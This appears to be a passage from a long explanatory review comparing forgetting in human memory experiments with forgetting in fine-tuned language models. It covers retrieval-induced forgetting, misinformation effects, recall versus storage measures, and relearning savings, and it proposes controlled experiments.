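Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so practice that could cause lasting forgetting requires further training. That training should use only facts the model already knows. To match the human effect, the model should then recall unpractised facts that share a cue with the practised ones less well than comparable facts that don't share that cue.

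The training rule described earlier, which pushes each wrong answer down in proportion to its probability, resembles inhibition. It follows from substituting the softmax formula into the loss for a question whose correct answer is $c$:

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The slope with respect to a wrong answer's logit $z_j$ comes only from the second term, and is $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k} = p_j$. For the correct answer, the first term subtracts 1, leaving $p_c - 1$. If training could change the logits directly, one step with learning rate $\eta$ would therefore produce

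$$\Delta z_c = \eta(1-p_c), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

The probabilities sum to one, so the correct answer rises by exactly as much as all the wrong answers fall in total.

For example, suppose a model has learned that an invented shipowner, Orlen Vask, owns four ships with different cargoes. Training on "Which of Orlen Vask's ships carries tea?" would have these effects if the four ships were the only candidates and $\eta$ were 1:

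| Ship | Probability before the step | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Tamarind (correct) | 50% | +0.50 |
| Petrel | 30% | −0.30 |
| Juniper | 15% | −0.15 |
| Solace | 5% | −0.05 |

Petrel is the strongest competing answer and weakens the most, as common fruits did in the 1994 experiment. Petrel is also the right answer to the question of which of Vask's ships carries salt. Whether the model forgets that fact depends on how much the change in its answers to the first question also affects its answers to the second.

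The grid of weights described earlier gives an estimate. If the output vectors for the ships have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the change in Petrel's logit on the salt question is

$$\Delta z_{\text{Petrel}} = -\eta\,p_{\text{Petrel}}\,(k_{\text{tea}} \cdot k_{\text{salt}})$$

where $k_{\text{tea}}$ and $k_{\text{salt}}$ are the keys of the two questions. Tamarind's logit on the salt question rises by $\eta(1-p_{\text{Tamarind}})$ times the same overlap. With the probabilities in the table and an overlap of 0.5, Petrel falls by 0.15 and Tamarind rises by 0.25, so Petrel's lead over Tamarind shrinks by 0.40. A single training step thus combines something like inhibition with something like competition.

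This only partly resembles inhibition, because training suppresses rival answers through correction rather than recall. It makes the same kind of correction whether the text is a question with its answer or a plain statement that Vask's tea ship is the Tamarind. Restudy and retrieval practice, which have very different effects on people, are therefore nearly the same operation for a model.

Most experiments on people also gave no feedback during practice. The closest equivalent in a model would be to let it answer and then train it on whatever it said. If it picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, the average change in any answer's logit is

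$$\eta \sum_a p_a\,(\mathbb{1}[a=j] - p_j) = \eta\,(p_j - p_j) = 0$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=j]$ is 1 when the model picks answer $j$ and 0 otherwise. Individual steps would still move the logits, but unselected practice would not favour any answer on average. Keeping only the correct answers would restore the push on rivals, because someone would again be supplying information about which answers are right. Impossible cues have no equivalent in ordinary training, since there is no correct answer to train on.

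A new cue should also reduce forgetting more in the model than it would in a person if inhibition caused the person's forgetting. The formula predicts almost no forgetting on a question about Petrel's captain if its key hardly overlaps with the tea question's key. This assumes that the output vectors stay fixed, but training can change them too, which could make Petrel slightly less likely as an answer to many questions.

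### What existing experiments on models can show

In a control experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, training a model only on known facts left its recall of held-out known facts stable. The held-out facts involved the same relations as the training facts, such as a place and its country. If each relation counts as a category, the result shows no sign of retrieval-induced forgetting, but this evidence is indirect because the experiment had a different purpose.

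This result is weak evidence because every relation in the test also appeared in the training data. In the 1994 experiment, students recalled 37.5% of the related words, which indicates forgetting only because they recalled 48.4% of the words from unpractised categories. The test has no similar baseline, so an improvement from learning the question format could hide a loss caused by practising related facts. The practised and held-out facts were also about different subjects, so their questions may not have shared enough of a cue. Finally, when a model already gives the right answer with 99% probability, all the rival answers share the remaining 1%, so training barely suppresses them.

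Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, tested a related effect on material in models' prompts. People who correctly reject a false statement about an event may later remember less about the event than people who confirm a true one. The researchers gave three older models a story about two students, then asked them to judge statements about it and recall it. GPT-3.5 forgot more after rejecting false statements than after confirming true ones. The effect was borderline in GPT-4o mini and absent in Llama 3 70B, perhaps because both remembered almost everything. Like the other prompt studies, this one can't show whether practising some facts damages others stored in the weights.

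### A direct test in a model's weights

None of the model experiments discussed so far combines practised and unpractised facts about the same subjects with an unpractised baseline. A researcher could do this with 1,000 invented shipowners like Vask, each with four ships. Each ship would have a cargo and its own captain. Cargoes would recur across owners, so the model would need both the owner and the cargo to identify a ship. Invented facts are suitable because people also show retrieval-induced forgetting for newly learned sets, such as the objects in a particular house in a story ($g = 0.33$).

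The researcher would first train the model until it answered most questions about owners and captains correctly but still assigned some probability to the wrong ships. They would then train it on questions about two of the four ships for half of the owners, with the other owners as the baseline. Repeating the experiment with the roles swapped would check that the result was not due to some ships or cargoes being easier to remember.

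The practice data should not repeat the original descriptions. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that retrieval-induced forgetting can last a week in people, but disappears if people see the unpractised items again at intervals during practice. Mixing the descriptions into the model's training could remove the effect in the same way.

In the test, the researcher would ask about the unpractised ships first by owner and cargo, then by captain. Using a fresh prompt for each question would remove the effect of recall order, which complicates many human experiments. The researcher could also use logits to detect damage too small to change an answer. To see whether Petrel itself had weakened, the researcher would compare its logit with those of ships belonging to the baseline owners.

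| Effect of practice | Question about owner and cargo | Question about captain |
|---|---|---|
| Practised ships become stronger rivals | Petrel loses ground to Tamarind, but not to baseline ships | No loss |
| The link from Vask to Petrel weakens | Petrel loses ground to baseline ships too | No loss |
| Petrel weakens as an answer to any question | Petrel loses ground to baseline ships too | Petrel loses ground here as well |

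In each case, the loss should be greater than for the baseline owners' unpractised ships, which were subject to the same general changes in the model. The simple grid of weights predicts a mixture of the first two rows. Only the third row would match the version of inhibition that Anderson and Spellman proposed.

To test for an effect of context, the researcher could ask the model the owner questions both in the wording of the original descriptions and in the wording used for practice. If the original wording restored the missing answers, practice would have changed which cues work, much as the video clips did in people. Other copies of the model could practise from plain statements instead of questions. On average, restudy causes little or no forgetting in people, but the training formula predicts that statements and questions will do similar damage to a model if their keys overlap equally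 with those of the unpractised facts.

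## Finding a lost fact with cues, choices and answer probabilities

Someone who fails an ordinary question about an old fact may still pass an easier test that adds a cue or offers a choice of answers. With a language model, researchers can also directly measure the probability it assigns to the right answer. How much a pass reveals about memory depends on what help the test gave.

### Category names after several lists

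In 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone showed that category names help people recall words they have just heard. Five years later, Tulving and Psotka asked whether the names would also reverse the forgetting caused by learning other lists. People learned between one and six lists of 24 words. Each list had six categories of four words, with the words in each category presented one after another. Tulving and Psotka then tested recall with and without the category names.

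Without the category names, people recalled about 70% of a list if no other list had followed it, and less with each list they learned afterwards. The later lists mainly made them miss whole categories. When they did remember a category, they recalled about as many of its words as they did without later lists. With the names, recall returned to about 70% and hardly depended on how many lists had come later, so most of the interference had affected access to the words.

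Cue overload can explain this. In *Tests of the generality of the cue-overload principle*, Gardiner (1983) describes how people might recall a categorised list in two steps. They use a general cue, such as "the list", to retrieve the category names, then use each name to retrieve its words. With six lists, the general cue covers up to 36 categories, but a category that appears in only one list still has just four words. Gardiner also warns that the explanation could be circular. The principle doesn't specify which cues people use, so psychologists can tell that a cue was overloaded only by seeing that recall was poor.

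Extra cues can also reduce recall. In the late 1960s Norman Slamecka showed people some of the words from a list again before they tried to recall the rest, and they recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no help. Gardiner reports an explanation for why category names help but these cues don't. A cue helps if it leads to a group of words the person would otherwise have missed, but interferes if the person could have reached that group anyway. When recall fails under a new cue, the cue may therefore be part of the cause.

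The category names did not bring back everything, and other analyses of list learning have found some damage to storage. Bäuml (1996), in *A Markov model for measuring storage loss and retrieval failure*, used lists that mixed related pairs, such as apple and pear, with single words. In his model, a person who has stored a pair as a unit recalls both words together or neither. Recalling only one word, or both at different moments, indicates that the person lost the unit or never stored it.

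Bäuml assumes that each later list breaks up a stored pair with probability $\beta$, and makes an unbroken pair irretrievable with probability $\gamma$. If a pair starts out intact and retrievable, then after $n$ later lists

$$P(\text{intact}) = (1-\beta)^n, \qquad P(\text{intact and retrievable}) = \big[(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\big]^n$$

With invented values of $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, 92% of pairs would still be intact after four lists, but people could retrieve only 48%. Bäuml notes that earlier analyses with a simpler model had found storage loss in some experiments as well as retrieval failure. Storage loss here means only that the link between apple and pear is gone, though the person may still remember both words.

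### Does misleading information overwrite a memory?

Offering a choice of answers removes much of the need to retrieve one. MacLeod describes a long series of experiments from 1914 in which Rosa Heine had people learn nonsense syllables and then either rest or study pictures, numbers or consonants. The later material impaired recall of the syllables but never impaired recognition. But in the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found that later information could badly impair people's choices between two answers, and argued that it had overwritten the original memory.

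In an experiment that Loftus and two colleagues published in 1978, people watched slides of a car accident in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A question asked afterwards mentioned one of the two signs in passing. People then chose between a slide with a stop sign and one with a yield sign. The share who chose correctly was 75% when the question had mentioned the right sign and 41%, worse than guessing, when it had mentioned the wrong one.

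Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that this result could occur without any damage to memory. Some people never notice the sign. Without misleading information, they guess and half of them are right, but many choose the wrong sign if they have just read about it. Others may remember both signs but trust the question more than their own memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore left the misleading option out of the test. In their experiments, people saw slides of a theft that showed, for example, a maintenance man handling a hammer. Some of them then read an account that called it a screwdriver. The usual test offered a choice between a hammer and a screwdriver, but the modified test replaced the screwdriver with a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. If the memory of the screwdriver had overwritten the memory of the hammer, misled people should have had to guess more often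 than the others on the modified test too.

An invented example shows why the usual test can't settle the question. Suppose that 50 of 100 people store the hammer in memory. In one case, the misleading account erases no memories, but 20 of those 50 people believe the account over their own memory. In the other case, the account erases those 20 people's memory of the hammer. In both cases, 30 of the other 50 people, who never stored the hammer, remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it.

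| | Correct with hammer or screwdriver | Correct with hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 75% | 75% |
| Misled, no memories erased | 40% | 75% |
| Misled, 20 memories erased | 40% | 65% |

Averaged over McCloskey and Zaragoza's six experiments, misled people chose correctly 37% of the time on the usual test, compared with 72% for people who weren't misled. On the modified test, the averages were 72% and 75%. In the example, a person whose memory of the hammer was erased still guesses right half the time, so a three-point difference would mean that about six people in a hundred had lost that memory. That is far too few to explain the 35-point drop on the usual test.

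The modified test is good evidence against wholesale overwriting, but it can miss subtler damage. It shows people the hammer, so it can't show whether they could have recalled it unaided. A weakened memory may also be enough to choose a hammer over a wrench. When psychologists later combined dozens of experiments using the modified test, they found that misled people did slightly but reliably worse.

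A deficit on this test would not prove that a memory was gone, either. Chandler's tests with nature scenes left out the interfering pictures and still showed a deficit, but the deficit disappeared within 48 hours.

The same precaution applies to a fine-tuned model. If it has learned that thousands of invented towns are in Greece, then Greece corresponds to the screwdriver. A fair test of whether the model still knows where Milan is would leave out Greece and offer Italy and Spain as the choices.

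### When the answer is right but the score is wrong

A model can also appear to lose facts because it has started to phrase its answers differently. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, then tested it on other subjects using MMLU, TriviaQA and PopQA. MMLU is a large set of exam questions with four options each, while TriviaQA and PopQA require short answers without offering options.

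| Test | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions of the kind used in training | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| TriviaQA | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| PopQA | 19.3% | 11.6% |

The model's scores held up wherever it could choose from options and fell sharply where it had to produce the answer. But the questions differed between the two formats, so the comparison described earlier, which tested the same facts in both, is stronger evidence of the pattern.

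They then looked at 300 TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the response. The scores in the table require an exact match, so a sentence that gives the right name and then explains it counts as wrong. The rest were wrong names, refusals, or valid answers that the scoring rule didn't accept. A second language model, used as a judge, gave the same label in 97.3% of cases.

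The long answers seem to come from the training data. Each medical example paired the correct option with an explanation, so fine-tuning also trained the model to explain its answers. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model starts with the right word and then adds an unnecessary explanation.

They also report a more forgiving score, F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives, then

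$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score fell by 14 points on TriviaQA, compared with 21 for exact matches. But like exact matching, it penalises long answers. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes a ten-word sentence containing that word, $P$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 1, so the score is 0.18.

A prompt that opened with four solved examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers. The examples show the short form the test requires, so most of the recoveries probably came from fixing the format. But only about 232 of the 300 failures were format or length mismatches, so at least 38 or so of the roughly 270 recoveries came from the other 68 failures. Some of those may have been cases of lost access, and others were valid answers that the scoring rule had rejected. Some recoveries may also be luck, since a new prompt changes many of a model's answers. Trying the same prompt on questions the model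 got wrong before fine-tuning would show how often a wrong answer becomes right by chance.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern "factual access failure" and count failures of expression as a major part of it. Under the definitions used here, most of these failures involve neither storage nor access. A model that writes the right name followed by an explanation has retrieved the fact, even though its answer is scored as wrong. If the 300 questions are typical, about five of the 21 points lost on TriviaQA would remain after removing the format and length mismatches.

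Multiple-choice scores did not all hold up in two smaller Qwen models. Their MMLU scores were stable, but on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, one fell from 64.8% to 49.0% and the other from 58.7% to 45.9%. The TruthfulQA score measures how much probability a model gives to true answers compared with false ones, so it can fall even if the answer the model rates most probable stays the same. One of these models also fell from 30.6% to 1.0% on TriviaQA. Since its MMLU score was stable, it more likely changed how it phrased its answers than lost nearly every fact.

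This study provides little evidence about the effect of learning unknown facts, because Chen and colleagues didn't choose the medical questions for being unfamiliar to the models. It is mainly relevant as a warning about measurement. The warning applies less to the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, who ruled out the question format as the cause with a control that used only known facts.

### Twenty invented facts, one after another

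In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) set up a closer parallel to learning successive lists by training a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts in sequence, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights and merged them into the model before starting the next.

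The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, and the other contained 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact in a particular situation. They then asked the model new questions about each fact. Some required the model only to state the fact, while others required the model to use it, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

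After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Training on varied examples might simply have made the model store each fact more firmly. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues changed the training for an early fact separately from the training for the ten facts that followed it. They did this for 24 early facts. The table gives the share of questions about the early facts that the model still answered correctly at the end.

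| Training for the early fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the form of the later facts shifted the model's recall of Zorvathine by about 38 points, but changing the form of the early fact had no clear effect.

Competition could explain this. A model trained repeatedly on one sentence may learn to produce it in response to almost any question, and varied examples would make this less likely. The intrusions from later facts fit this explanation. But repeating a sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of training steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may partly explain why varied examples did less damage.

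General damage to the model could also have lowered the scores. After the model was trained on varied examples of twenty facts, its average on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when O'Neill and colleagues put the invented facts in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required it to use them. It answered about 46% correctly without the facts in the prompt, so most of its failures did not come from an inability to understand the questions or reason about the facts. The researchers ran this check only on the model trained on varied examples, not on the one whose score fell to 1%.

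### What remains in the probabilities

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of facts that the model could no longer use. For each fact, they measured the log-probability the model gave to a standard statement of it at three moments, which were before any training, just after the model learned the fact, and at the end. The share of the gain that survived is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{learned}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

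where $\ell$ is the log-probability. Over three runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. In these cases it had kept a median of 69% of the gain.

The 69% is the share of the gain in log-probability that remained, not the share of the fact that survived. Suppose the log-probability of a statement rises from −60 to −20 when the model learns it, then falls to −32.4. The model has kept 69% of the gain, but the statement is now about 240,000 times less probable than at its peak, because a fall of 12.4 in the log-probability divides the probability by $e^{12.4}$. The statement is still far more probable than it was before the model learned it. Whether that is enough for the model to answer a question depends on the probabilities of the competing answers.

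Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the particular fact. After twenty rounds of training on short statements about invented things, a model might assign a higher probability to any such statement. A useful control would be a false version of each statement, such as one saying that Zorvathine melts when heated. A larger remaining gain for the true version than for the false one would show that the model had retained some information about which version it learned.

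O'Neill and colleagues describe their evidence for lost access as indirect, because it rests on the probability of one statement per fact. They did not show that the forgotten facts can be recovered, for instance by reading the answers from the model's internal states, and they did not identify how access was lost. The facts were also invented, and most contradicted what the model already knew, so facts from pretraining might behave differently.

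A comparison between answers is more informative than the probability of one statement. Gekhman and several co-authors introduced such a measure in *Inside-Out* (2025). For a given question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often the model scored the correct answer higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(a) > S(b)\big]$$

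Here $C$ is the set of correct answers, $W$ is the set of incorrect answers, and $S$ is the score. $C$ may include several phrasings of the same answer. A value of 1 means the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

They computed $K$ once using the probabilities the model gives to answers and once using scores from a probe trained to judge from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. Across three open models, $K$ was on average about 40% higher in relative terms with the probe's scores than with the probabilities. For some questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model did not produce the correct one in 1,000 attempts. The researchers call this hidden knowledge.

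Such a measure can mislead after fine-tuning. In the earlier table for Milan, Italy has three rivals. It outranks only Spain when access is lost, and only Greece and Poland when storage is lost. $K$ computed from the model's own probabilities would therefore be 1/3 for the intact fact and 2/3 for the lost one. The researcher would have to leave the newly trained answers, Greece and Poland, out of $W$, as McCloskey and Zaragoza left out the screwdriver. With only Spain as a rival, $K$ is 1 for the intact fact and 0 for the lost one.

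### Recall in ordinary models, and the effect of reasoning

*Inside-Out* examined models as their developers had released them, as did Calderon and colleagues, whose tests for storage and reliable access appeared at the start. Neither study measured damage from fine-tuning, but their results show how often a model fails to recall a stored fact when nobody has tried to disrupt it.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts by the study's definition, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Larger models stored more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. As storage improved, failures to recall stored facts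 made up a growing share of the errors.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited ones. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Most models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source gave the information. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of options, so Calderon and colleagues concluded that the models had stored the connection but had trouble recalling it in reverse.

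When models built for reasoning could write intermediate text before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11.

The models' answers became more consistent when they reasoned, which suggests that reasoning didn't raise the number of correct answers by making guesses more varied. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it has stored, much as people recall a word on the tip of the tongue by thinking of related things. The text a model writes while reasoning would then give it cues. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts they had stored.

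Ordinary models already have trouble recalling stored facts, so a failure to recall one after fine-tuning may not be new damage. This is another reason to compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues mention training on new facts after pretraining as one possible reason that models fail to express what they have stored, but they did not test it.

Reasoning could help test whether a model can still recover a fact after fine-tuning on unknown facts. If the model answers that Milan is in Greece when it responds immediately, but answers Italy after reasoning, it has recovered the answer without outside help. But it may have inferred this from two other facts, that Milan has a famous opera house, La Scala, and that La Scala is in Italy, without recovering its old link between Milan and Italy. An invented person's birthplace would make a better test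 if the model had learned nothing else from which to infer it.

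## Relearning as a test of what remains

A relearning test teaches someone an old fact again, instead of helping them find it with a cue or a choice of answers. It measures how much less practice they need than for a fact they never knew, a reduction psychologists call savings. People can show savings for material they fail to recall or recognise, so the method may also suit a language model that no longer gives the right answer.

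### Measuring memory by the work it saves

In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus described three explanations of forgetting that were current in his day. In the first, old impressions persist unchanged but newer ones cover them. In the second, old impressions weaken as newer ones push them down. In the third, a complex memory breaks up and loses some of its parts. He thought people's experience of their own forgetting was too vague to decide between these explanations, so he looked for something he could measure.

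He memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and then relearned them to the same standard. His measure was

$$Q = 100\,\frac{L - L_t}{L - 85}$$

where $L$ is the number of seconds he first needed to learn a set of eight lists and $L_t$ is the number he needed to relearn it after a delay $t$. He subtracted 85 seconds from the first learning time because the two final recitations took about that long. If he needed 1,085 seconds the first time and 748 the second, for example, he saved 337 seconds out of 1,000, or 33.7%. That is the average he found after a day. He saved 58% after 19 minutes, about a quarter after six days and about a fifth after a month.

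Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, worked out what this percentage means if a memory's strength grows in proportion to practice time. Leave out the recitations, and suppose that each second of practice adds $\nu$ to the strength and that a fraction $f$ of the strength survives the delay. Relearning has to make up the rest:

$$\nu L = f\,\nu L + \nu L_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

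Savings then equals the surviving fraction, however strong the memory was to begin with.

They tested the assumption on another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he repeated six lists a fixed number of times and finished learning them the next day. Finishing took him 1,270 seconds without any earlier practice and 454 seconds after 64 repetitions. Those repetitions had taken about 2,570 seconds, so each second of practice saved a little under a third of a second the next day. Smaller amounts of practice saved time at nearly the same rate.

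The assumption does not hold for a language model. Under the training rule described earlier, each update raises the correct answer's logit by less as the answer becomes more probable, so a model that relearns a fact in 20% fewer updates has not necessarily kept 20% of it. Even in people, savings can't prove that a memory is intact, because a weakened memory also takes less work to relearn than a new one takes to learn.

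### Pairs that people could not recognise

Ebbinghaus relearned whole lists, including any syllables he could still recall. In 1971 the psychologist Thomas Nelson introduced a method that tests only forgotten items. *Bilingual Episodic Memory* (MacLeod, 1976) describes how people learn 16 to 20 pairs of numbers and words, such as 56–CAR, and return four to seven weeks later for a test that identifies the words they can no longer recall. They then study a list in which some of the forgotten pairs are unchanged and others have a different word. If they do better on the unchanged pairs, the difference can't be due to practice at learning lists, because practice would help with both.

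People relearned the unchanged pairs better, and in 1978 Nelson found the same for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise. But they had learned the pairs by practising recall, and Nelson also measured savings with a recall test. Recognition was the only kind of test they hadn't practised, so it might have missed some memories because it was unfamiliar. Groninger and Groninger instead had students learn the pairs through recognition tests.

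Savings remained even for pairs that students had neither recalled nor matched correctly. The 13-point advantage reported earlier was for recall of these pairs within eight seconds. When the students matched numbers with nouns again after the extra study trial, they got 46.0% of these old pairs right, compared with 33.7% of the new combinations. The advantage in recall was larger for pairs they had failed to recall but had matched correctly (60.0% against 27.3%), though this comparison included only about 40 pairs of each kind. The larger advantage fits Groninger and Groninger's weak-trace explanation, because a stronger trace needs less practice before it can be recalled.

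New combinations are an imperfect control because a student's faint remaining link between 17 and QUEEN could make 17–RIVER harder to learn as well as making 17–QUEEN easier. Part of the measured savings may then come from interference with the new pair. The savings would still be evidence that some of the link has survived, but their size is a poor guide to how much.

Other experiments showed that people sometimes keep only part of what they learned. People who had forgotten 56–CAR found 56–VEHICLE or 56–BUICK easier to learn than an unrelated word, but synonyms such as AUTO were not reliably easier. MacLeod's own experiment used French and English words. After five weeks, students relearned a forgotten pair about equally well whether the word was shown in its original language or in translation, so they had kept its meaning but apparently not its language.

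A model might likewise quickly relearn that Milan is in Italy because it still associates Milan with southern Europe. A researcher could test this by teaching other copies of the model that Milan is in Spain. If they learned this just as fast, the savings would not show that the model had kept the link to Italy in particular.

Savings also depend on the test that follows relearning. In *The Six R's of Remembering*, MacLeod summarises experiments he published in 1988 with words, line drawings and photographs. People showed savings even for items they had failed to recognise, but only when the test after relearning was recall rather than recognition. He thought relearning might therefore help people retrieve an item as well as store it. But Groninger and Groninger found savings on their matching test, so the difference between recall and recognition may depend on the materials or the form of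 the test.

Savings may last for most of a lifetime. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of one co-author, the psychologist Richard Atkinson, who had memorised lists of adjectives in 1954 for his doctoral research. He learned two lists made from those adjectives. Half of each list was in the original order and half was scrambled. Over repeated trials, he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, without noticing that the words came from his dissertation.

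Maxcey and colleagues call the result anecdotal because it comes from one person and two short lists. They suggest that the memory of the word order survived because later experience rarely interfered with it. Atkinson must have met words like "angry" and "timid" many times in 67 years, but rarely one right after the other.

### Old items that come back without retraining

In the late 1980s, evidence of savings, the faster relearning of material learned before, changed how some researchers saw catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. McCloskey and Cohen's network got every old sum wrong after learning new ones, which looked like complete loss. In 1989 Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks relearned such material quickly. Before relearning, the networks could not answer the old questions, but they had lost less than a score of zero suggested. The rats in French's review showed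 no savings, so by this measure they had lost more.

Retraining a network on some old items can also restore others. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut showed this in 1987 with a network that had two weights on every connection, one that changed slowly and lasted, and one that changed quickly and faded. After new learning had degraded a set of associations, they retrained the network on a few of them. The rest improved too, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that the new learning had made.

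A much smaller network shows how this can happen. Suppose its output for item $i$ is

$$y_i = g\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a weight that serves only that item and $g$ is a weight that all the items share. The network has learned to answer +1 for item A and −1 for item B, with $g = 1$, $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = -1$. New learning then reduces $g$ to 0.2, so the answers shrink to 0.2 and −0.2. If a researcher retrains the network on A alone, in small steps that reduce its squared error, $g$ rises to about 0.79 and $w_A$ to about 1.26. The answer for A is +1 again, and the answer for B has gone from −0.2 to −0.79 without any training on B.

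| Network before retraining on A | Answer for B before | Answer for B after |
|---|---|---|
| Learned B, then the shared weight shrank | −0.2 | −0.79 |
| Learned B, then lost B's own weight | 0 | 0 |
| Never learned B | 0 | 0 |

Recovery of B after retraining on A is better evidence that B was still stored than fast relearning of B itself, because retraining on A supplies no information about B's answer. But this test detects only some kinds of damage, since retraining on A can't restore B's own weight if it is gone.

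An improvement on untrained items could also be ordinary generalisation, in which training on A helps with B even if the network never learned B. Paul Atkins and Jaap Murre separated generalisation from recovery in 1998. In networks with a hidden layer between input and output, untrained items recovered even when there was nothing to generalise. The more they recovered, the further the weights had moved back toward their values after the original learning. Networks without a hidden layer showed no such recovery. They have no equivalent of the shared weight $g$, which acts on every item's own weight.

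Inman Harvey and James Stone reported in 1996 that training a network on a new, unrelated set of associations usually improved its imperfect recall of an old set. If damage has pushed the weights in a random direction, part of that displacement also adds to the error on the new set, so the first steps of new training tend to undo some of it. Fine-tuning does not displace weights at random, so this explanation may not apply to a fine-tuned language model. Still, the result means that researchers can't assume recovery during unrelated training comes from something the two sets of facts share.

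The retraining tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger, described earlier, apply the same principle to language models.

### One fact with three histories

Quick relearning is weak evidence that a model retained information unless a model that never had the information learns it more slowly. Research on deliberately removing information from models uses the same standard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has had information removed with one retrained from scratch without it. The retrained model should not produce the information after training on other material.

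Zhou built a control of this kind for individual facts, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts like the one about Myrorak's element. The facts were of six kinds, each with eight possible answers and twelve subjects per answer. Zhou discarded candidate facts for which the untrained model already ranked the chosen answer first. Zhou used one group of 384 facts to choose the settings and the other 192 for the main results.

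Different copies of the model learned different things about the same subject:

| History | What the copy reads about Myrorak's element | What else it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | It is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code |
| Control | Nothing | Myrorak's registry code, and that Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | It is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code |

The control copy sees both words as often as the learned copy does, so it accounts for any savings that come from familiarity with an odd name or a made-up word. The wrong copy accounts for any improvement that comes simply from having answered a question about Myrorak's element before. Zhou rotated the 192 facts so that each went through every history in some copy, which kept easy facts from collecting in one group.

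All the copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with none of the old ones mixed in. After 100 updates, when forgetting was deepest, Zhou taught each fact to each copy in a separate run. The measure was the log-odds of the right answer,

$$\ell = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1 - \tilde p}$$

where $\tilde p$ is the right answer's share of the total probability the model gives to the eight possible answers. Zhou recorded how far $\ell$ had risen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, and averaged the five figures. Savings is the average for the learned copy minus the average for the control copy.

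The learned copies gained 0.177 nats more than the controls, which means that relearning raised the odds of the right answer by a further factor of $e^{0.177}$, or about 1.19. The advantage ranged from 0.160 to 0.209 nats across three runs, and the 95% confidence interval was above zero in each. In a separate set of three runs with all three histories, the advantage was 0.170 nats, and the interval was above zero in two of them.

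The wrong copies relearned no faster than the controls, with an average difference of −0.002, so practice at the question does not seem to explain the savings. But these copies had also learned a competing answer, which could have cancelled a benefit from practice. Zhou suggests that a better control would expose a model to the question without consistently teaching it any one answer.

### How much the saving amounts to

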